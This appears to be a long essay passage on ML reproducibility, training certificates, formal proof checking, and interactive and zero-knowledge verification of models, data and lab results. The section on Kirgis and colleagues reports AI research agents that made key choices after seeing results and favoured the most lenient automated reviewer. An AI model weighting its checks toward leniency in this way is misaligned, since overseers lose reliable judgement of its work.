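In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Edward Raff describes trying to reproduce 255 papers without looking at their authors' code. He succeeded with 162. Whether the authors had released code was at best a weak sign of success. Raff emailed 50 authors with questions, and he reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied but only one of the other 24. The papers may have left out details that only their authors knew, though it's also possible that careful researchers are more likely to answer email. Raff made all the attempts himself, so the success rates partly reflect his expertise.

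His finding about code casts doubt on a more optimistic estimate. In *The embrace of open science*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) examined 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. The share with both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, and they estimate that reproducibility rose from 28% to 64%. They inferred reproducibility from the documentation without repeating the experiments. Better documentation makes re-execution easier, but it doesn't show that another team could get the same result from the paper alone.

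The outcome of re-execution also depends on where it starts. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that repeated the analyses in a psychology journal. The teams fully reproduced 58.2% of the articles when they started from the authors' final datasets, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data, because they also had to reconstruct how the authors had cleaned the data and which cases they had left out. A training certificate that begins with a finished dataset likewise leaves out how the laboratory filtered the data, and that choice could favour method A.

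### Good engineering, rejected research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues tested how much technical skill can achieve without good research judgement. They gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions by human researchers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model and access to GPUs. They read the literature, set up the machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote the papers without human help.

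The original authors then graded both results as conference reviewers and rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The reviewers objected to weak experimental design and unsupported conclusions, and one thought the agents had made important choices only after seeing the results. A certificate for each experiment would not have resolved any of these objections.

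Automated review tools flagged many of the weaknesses that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly kept to their original direction and gave the most weight to the most lenient tool. Neither agent spent half of its budget, so a lack of money didn't stop them from running more experiments.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had also answered the same questions, which may have made them harsher towards an approach different from their own. But they knew the subject well, and the automated tools had raised many of the same objections.

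### The case for certificates

Defenders of certified training can accept all of this and still argue that certificates would improve research. Liu and Sharma blame much of the field's trouble on inconsistent baselines, unequal comparisons and undeclared changes to training. A reader who can't rule out invented results or hidden data has to consider those possibilities before assessing the experiment's design. Certificates can remove most of that doubt, as long as their security holds.

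Certified training runs could make baselines fairer. On a shared leaderboard of certified runs, the entry for method B can come from people who know B well and are motivated to tune it well. A laboratory proposing a rival method would then have to beat their result instead of its own poorly tuned version of B. This works only if the entries use the same test and comparable amounts of data and computation, all of which a certificate can record.

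Cost is another strong argument against reproducing every paper. ICML received 23,918 submissions in 2026. At SAI's median of $8,900 per paper, reproducing all of them would cost more than $200 million, and the total would probably be higher because some papers cost far more than the median. Training Witnesses puts a much smaller cost on the trainer, but it requires trust in the program that signs the record. A complete, checkable record of the run would also have prevented many of the failures in SAI's audit, such as missing files and results that don't match the paper.

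If a certificate showed that an experiment took place, reviewers could spend more time on the choice of test, the tuning of the baseline and the scope of the claim. They might instead read the certificate as a sign that the whole paper is sound and look less closely. A conference could test which happens by showing certificates to half of its reviewers and comparing how many planted design faults each group catches.

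## Whether a scientific conclusion can itself be certified

Even if every run has a flawless certificate, a reviewer still has to judge the experiment's test, baseline and the scope of its claim. A reviewer of a mathematical theorem can leave much more to a machine, because a program can check the theorem itself as well as the calculations behind it.

### Why a small checker is enough in mathematics

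A formal proof spells out every step of an argument in a language a computer can read. Each step must follow from earlier ones by one of a few logical rules. For example, "B" follows from "A" and "if A, then B". A program checks that every step obeys a rule, so it doesn't matter who or what found the proof.

Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, credit N. G. de Bruijn with the reason for trusting a proof checker, which is that it can be short enough for a person to read, even though the proof may take up several megabytes. A system satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs, so doubters can use a checker of their own. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system for proving that programs are safe to run. Its users have to trust fewer than 2,700 lines of code, including the logic and the definition of safety.

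Some proof systems keep no record of the steps in a proof. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, describes systems in which a small protected core carries out each step, and only that core can create a theorem. A sceptic has to trust the core, much as a verifier who accepts a signed statement from trusted hardware has to trust the chip.

Formal proofs can also cover very large computations. The Four Colour Theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Its proof depends on a computer check of 633 configurations, which involves millions of cases. Barendregt and Wiedijk point out that a formal proof of this kind must also show that the computation's result implies the theorem. The checker therefore verifies both the computation and the step from it to the conclusion.

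The checker can't confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three formal versions of a standard theorem, that a continuous function on a compact set (such as a closed interval) reaches a maximum. One is correct. Another is false because it omits the condition that the set isn't empty. The third is trivially true and has nothing to do with maxima, so a checker would accept a proof of it. In a pilot study, 19% of an AI system's translations of graduate-level statements changed the meaning in some way. The instructions to the AI model in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) describe this as the main way such translations fail, and require the model to leave a proof unfinished rather than weaken the statement.

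An accepted proof establishes the theorem if the checker works, the axioms are acceptable and the formal statement matches the intended claim. A reader can judge whether the statement matches without following the proof, since even a very long proof may have a statement of only a few lines.

### What an empirical claim adds

Part of the laboratory's result can be proved, as a theorem can. "On these 1,000 questions, with this scoring code, A's model got 612 right and B's got 600" is a statement about a finite computation, so a cryptographic proof can settle it.

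The claim that "A's model would do better on all questions of this kind" also covers questions nobody has asked. A proof shows that the 633 configurations are enough for every map, but no one can prove that 1,000 questions are enough for all the others. The laboratory has to assume that its questions are random draws from a larger population and accept a standard error of about 1.5 points in each model's score. More questions would reduce that error but wouldn't correct for a sample that wasn't random.

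The conclusion that A's model is better at mathematics depends on the questions measuring mathematical ability. If 30% of the questions are faulty, as OpenAI estimated for one coding benchmark, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of something other than mathematical ability.

Saying "Method A is better" extends the claim to every model that someone might train with either method, so each sample is now a whole training run.

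### Checking that a model is nearly the best of its class

Some theoretical work shows how to certify more than the correct execution of a program. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020), Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues consider a client who pays a company to train a model. The client wants assurance about the model's quality, however the company obtained it. A proof of execution can't provide this, because correctly executed training can still produce a poor model.

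Their guarantee compares the model with a class of possible models, such as all decision trees of a certain size. Let L(h) be the share of cases that model h gets wrong in the population of interest. With high probability, the verifier either rejects or ends up with a model for which

L(h) ≤ (lowest error in the class) + ε

The left side is easy to check. The verifier collects fresh cases at random, runs the model on them and counts the errors. The number of cases needed depends on ε but not on how complicated the class is. The right side is harder to check because a model that is wrong 15% of the time may be the best in its class or much worse than the best, and a verifier who searched the whole class to find out would be repeating the company's work.

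The company can help by proving that no model in the class does better. Suppose the class consists of rules that predict that a machine part will fail if its temperature reaches some cutoff. The company's best rule is wrong for 15% of parts. To show that no other cutoff would do better, it makes two claims about the population:

- 15% of parts stayed below 40 degrees but failed anyway.
- 15% of parts reached 60 degrees or more but didn't fail.

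A cutoff of 60 or lower is wrong about every part in the second group, and a higher cutoff is wrong about every part in the first, so every rule in the class has an error of at least 15%. The verifier only has to check the sizes of the two groups, which takes a small, fixed number of fresh cases for a given accuracy.

The saving grows when there are d types of part, each with its own cutoff. Learning all the cutoffs takes a number of cases roughly proportional to d, while verifying them takes roughly √d. For 10,000 types, that means 10,000 cases to learn and 100 to verify, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The guarantee is looser here, because the model's error may be up to twice the lowest in the class, plus ε. But Goldwasser and colleagues show that learning still takes about d cases even with this looser target, so the saving comes from the company's help.

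They also prove that for another class of models, even with help, the verifier needs about as many cases to check a solution as to find one.

The verifier's own cases serve the same purpose as replay in proof-of-learning. A dishonest company doesn't know which cases the verifier will draw, so it can't fit its model or its claims to them. zkLLMPoT uses the same principle when the auditor picks the test texts after the trainer has committed to the weights.

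Fresh cases can also test whether the company labels data honestly. Suppose unlabelled cases are cheap but each label requires an expensive laboratory test. In one protocol, the verifier gets a small number of cases labelled independently, mixes them with many unlabelled ones and sends them all, without labels, for the company to label. The verifier rejects if any of the company's labels disagrees with one it already knows, and otherwise trains a model on the company's labels. To get within 10 percentage points of the best model with 95% confidence, the verifier needs only 148 known labels, whatever the class of models. A company that mislabelled 2.5% of the cases would pass with a probability of about 0.975¹⁴⁸, or 2.4%.

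### Certificates that readers check with their own data

These protocols require the company to answer each verifier's messages. In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026), a trainer instead publishes a certificate with the model, and any reader can check whether the result holds for their own population without exchanging messages with the trainer.

The method applies to algorithms that make a series of queries to the data, each depending on earlier answers. Gradient descent is one, since each step queries the average gradient at the current weights. Later queries depend on the particular sample and may fit its quirks, so answering the whole series reliably requires a lot of data. The number of samples needed for k queries is proportional to about √k.

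A reader with a published list of questions and answers can check them all on one sample, because the questions were settled before the reader collected any data and can't have been chosen in response to it. The sample size needed grows only with the logarithm of k, the number of questions, rather than with √k. For 10,000 questions, √k is 100 and the natural logarithm is about 9.

If the reader's population differs from the trainer's in a way that affects the answers, the reader rejects the certificate. A hospital could therefore check a published diagnostic model against a modest sample of its own patients without knowing whose records the trainer used.

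However, the reader saves data but not computation. In Ngo and Kim's construction, the reader must work through the whole algorithm again, which for a language model would take roughly as much computation as the original training. Ngo and Kim also show that, for a large family of protocols that certify the best model of a class, the number of averages the verifier must estimate grows exponentially with the square root of the class's complexity. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) provides more general tools, but applies them to certain classes of simple yes-or-no functions, not to large neural networks.

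### What a study would gain from this

Most replications check one specific finding, and an ordinary fresh sample is enough for that. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using their protocols for claims that no other explanation fits the data better. Their example is a study finding that accordion players get a certain cancer more often. Accordion players may also be older, so the study has to show that age doesn't explain the pattern. This amounts to claiming that its explanation is nearly the best in a class that includes age and other factors. A negative claim, such as "no genetic variant on this chromosome is associated with the disease", has the same form.

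The claim that a baseline had fair tuning also depends on training runs that the laboratory never did. In the previous section's example, B would have beaten A at a learning rate that the laboratory never tried. If the claim were "A beats B at the best of these ten learning rates", the laboratory would have to show that none of the ten gives B a higher score. But each fresh case here is a new training run, so the verifier would need a lot of compute to collect hundreds of them. The laboratory also chooses the ten rates, and B's best rate may not be among them.

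### Certifying properties of a dataset

Related work certifies facts about a population of data rather than about a model. For example, a company selling a dataset might claim that the data covers a certain number of medical conditions. If there are N possible conditions, a buyer working alone needs nearly N random records to estimate how many occur, because rare ones seldom turn up in a small sample. According to *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026), Herman and Rothblum showed in 2022 that a buyer who can question the seller needs only about √N. If N is a million, the sample shrinks from about a million records to about a thousand. The same reduction applies to checking the data's entropy, which measures how evenly the values are spread, and its distance from a perfectly even spread.

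Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, call even √N records "deeply unrealistic" for a buyer, who would have to get them from the dataset on sale. Some claims need about that many under any protocol, such as the claim that the values are evenly spread. But Canonne and colleagues prove that the opposite claim, that the values are far from evenly spread, needs only a fixed number of records, however large N is.

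A guessing game shows how this is possible. In each round, the buyer secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to send the seller a random record from the dataset or a value picked uniformly at random from all the possibilities. The seller then guesses which it was. If the dataset is perfectly even, the two look alike and the seller is right half the time. If it is so uneven that an honest, informed seller is right 95% of the time, that seller has a 99% chance of getting at least eight of ten rounds right. A seller with an even dataset has only a 5.5% chance. The buyer needs at most ten records, even if there are billions of possible values.

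The table shows how the number of samples grows with the size of the problem, ignoring constants and, in the first two rows, logarithmic factors.

| What the verifier wants to establish | Without a prover | With a prover's help |
|---|---|---|
| d cutoffs are nearly the best (Goldwasser and colleagues) | d | √d |
| How many of N possible values occur (Herman and Rothblum) | N | √N |
| The data are far from evenly spread over N values (Canonne and colleagues) | At least N / log N | A fixed number |
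| The result of k successive questions holds (Ngo and Kim) | √k | log k |

All these results assume that the verifier's samples come from the population of interest. A hospital that checks a model only on its adult patients does not learn how well the model works on children. A verifier who draws fresh questions from a faulty benchmark gets questions with the same faults as the laboratory's, and can then correctly certify that a model is nearly the best on that faulty benchmark.

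### When the answer comes from a laboratory or a person

Many conclusions depend on something outside the computation, such as a physical measurement or a human judgment. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, study computations that consult such a source, which they call an oracle. In one example, a company has used AI to design a drug molecule and wants to convince a possible partner that the molecule has certain properties. The partner could test a sample, but could also analyse it to learn the molecule's structure, which is the company's trade secret.

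Earlier work had shown that no general method lets a verifier check every such computation with much less work than running it. Sampled replay is also weak here, because it easily misses a single false result, which may be enough to change the conclusion. Efficient checking is possible if a few false results would barely affect the conclusion, as with a test score, or if an honest opponent can point out a false result.

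Chiesa and colleagues prove that privacy is impossible in general too, even if the verifier does as much work as the original computation. In a simplified version of their argument, the company claims that one of about a million candidate molecules passes 20 tests, each of which a molecule passes or fails at random. Each molecule has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing all 20, and there is about a 37% chance that none does.

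Now suppose a lying company picks any molecule and follows the honest procedure, except that it pretends every test result was a pass. Its messages are then identical to those of an honest company whose molecule passed. The partner can detect the lie only by testing the molecule, which requires knowing its structure. Any protocol must therefore either let some liars succeed or reveal the secret. Adding a second AI system to argue against the company doesn't solve this, because that system and the partner can't test the molecule unless together they can work out its structure.

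The proof assumes that test results are random and unrelated. Real molecules with similar structures often behave alike, so a private check may exist for some particular drug claims. The result rules out only a method that works for every computation of this kind.

The solution is for the laboratory to sign its answers:

1. The company sends the molecule to a testing laboratory, which returns each result with a digital signature. The signature covers both the molecule and the result, so the company can't attach a good result to a different molecule.
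2. The company keeps the molecule and the signed results secret.
3. It gives the partner a zero-knowledge proof that it has a molecule with validly signed results, and that those results support its claim.

The partner doesn't need to contact the laboratory or see the molecule. Once the signatures exist, checking them is an ordinary computation, so the usual cryptographic methods work. Chiesa and colleagues show that this allows every computation of this kind to be checked efficiently and privately, given standard cryptographic assumptions. The same approach works for human judgment. A physician could sign an assessment of an employee's medical records, and the employee could prove to an employer that the assessment supports "fit to work at heights" without showing the records.

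The partner now has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key secret. If a technician swaps two samples, the false result carries a valid signature. The signer also sees the molecule, so the company has to trust the signer too.

Chiesa and colleagues model the outside source as a function, which always returns the same output for the same input, but a laboratory test can give different results on different days. A company could therefore repeat a test until it passes and leave the failures out of its proof. If a useless molecule passes by chance 5% of the time, ten tests have about a 40% chance of producing at least one signed pass. The laboratory could prevent the company from hiding failures by numbering its tests of each molecule and signing the total, much as a ledger records every training run.

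For the comparison of A and B, the outside source might be people who mark the models' answers. Their signatures would be weak evidence if they worked for the laboratory that developed A. Using independent markers would prevent the laboratory from inventing marks, but the markers could all still prefer long answers to correct ones.

### How much of the inference can become formal

One reading of this work is that scientific conclusions can become steadily more like theorems. The laboratory could replace "A beats B" with a precise claim:

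average over s and q of [score of A(s) on q − score of B(s) on q] > 0

where s is a random seed, q is a question from a named source, and A(s) and B(s) are the models that two fixed programs produce from that seed. The laboratory declares the statistical test in advance. A proof assistant can then check that, if seeds and questions are random draws, the test wrongly finds an advantage at most 5% of the time. Certificates can show that the seeds came from a public source and that the training and scoring ran as declared. A system such as STAR can log every use of the test data.

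The result is a conditional statement, much of which can be checked mechanically. Supporters of formalization can add that mathematics needs judgment too. Barendregt and Wiedijk write that mathematical certainty ultimately depends on a mental judgment that the steps are correct. Proof checkers are still useful because they reduce what people must judge to a few lines.

On the other reading, the hardest judgments in science lie outside those few lines. Paulson argues that mathematicians usually start with shared definitions, but that a formal description of a real-world problem can only be imprecise. He complains that computer security researchers have often chosen dubious formal models that favour the result they wanted. Even careful work may need many corrections. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), the team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, extensively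 revised its formal specification to match the intended behaviour.

The laboratory's formula illustrates this difficulty. It specifies a source of questions but gives no reason to think that those questions measure mathematical ability. It also specifies program B, but B's supporters might have written a better version. The laboratory could answer the objection about B by adding more versions to the claim, which would require more training runs. It could also add larger models, but only up to the size it can afford to train. A reader who wants to know which method will be better for a model a thousand times larger has to extrapolate, because no one has trained models at that scale yet.

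How far a field can formalize its claims depends on how much its researchers already agree on. Geneticists studying whether variants on a chromosome are associated with a disease can agree fairly well on how to read a genome and diagnose the disease, so a formal claim leaves out little that matters to them. Machine-learning researchers have no comparable agreement on what makes one training method better than another, so choosing the question and the measure will probably remain a matter of judgment, even if every later step becomes formal.

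A precise claim would still make disagreements easier to pursue. A critic who thinks the questions measure the wrong thing could name another source of questions and test the same committed models on it, without repeating the two training runs.
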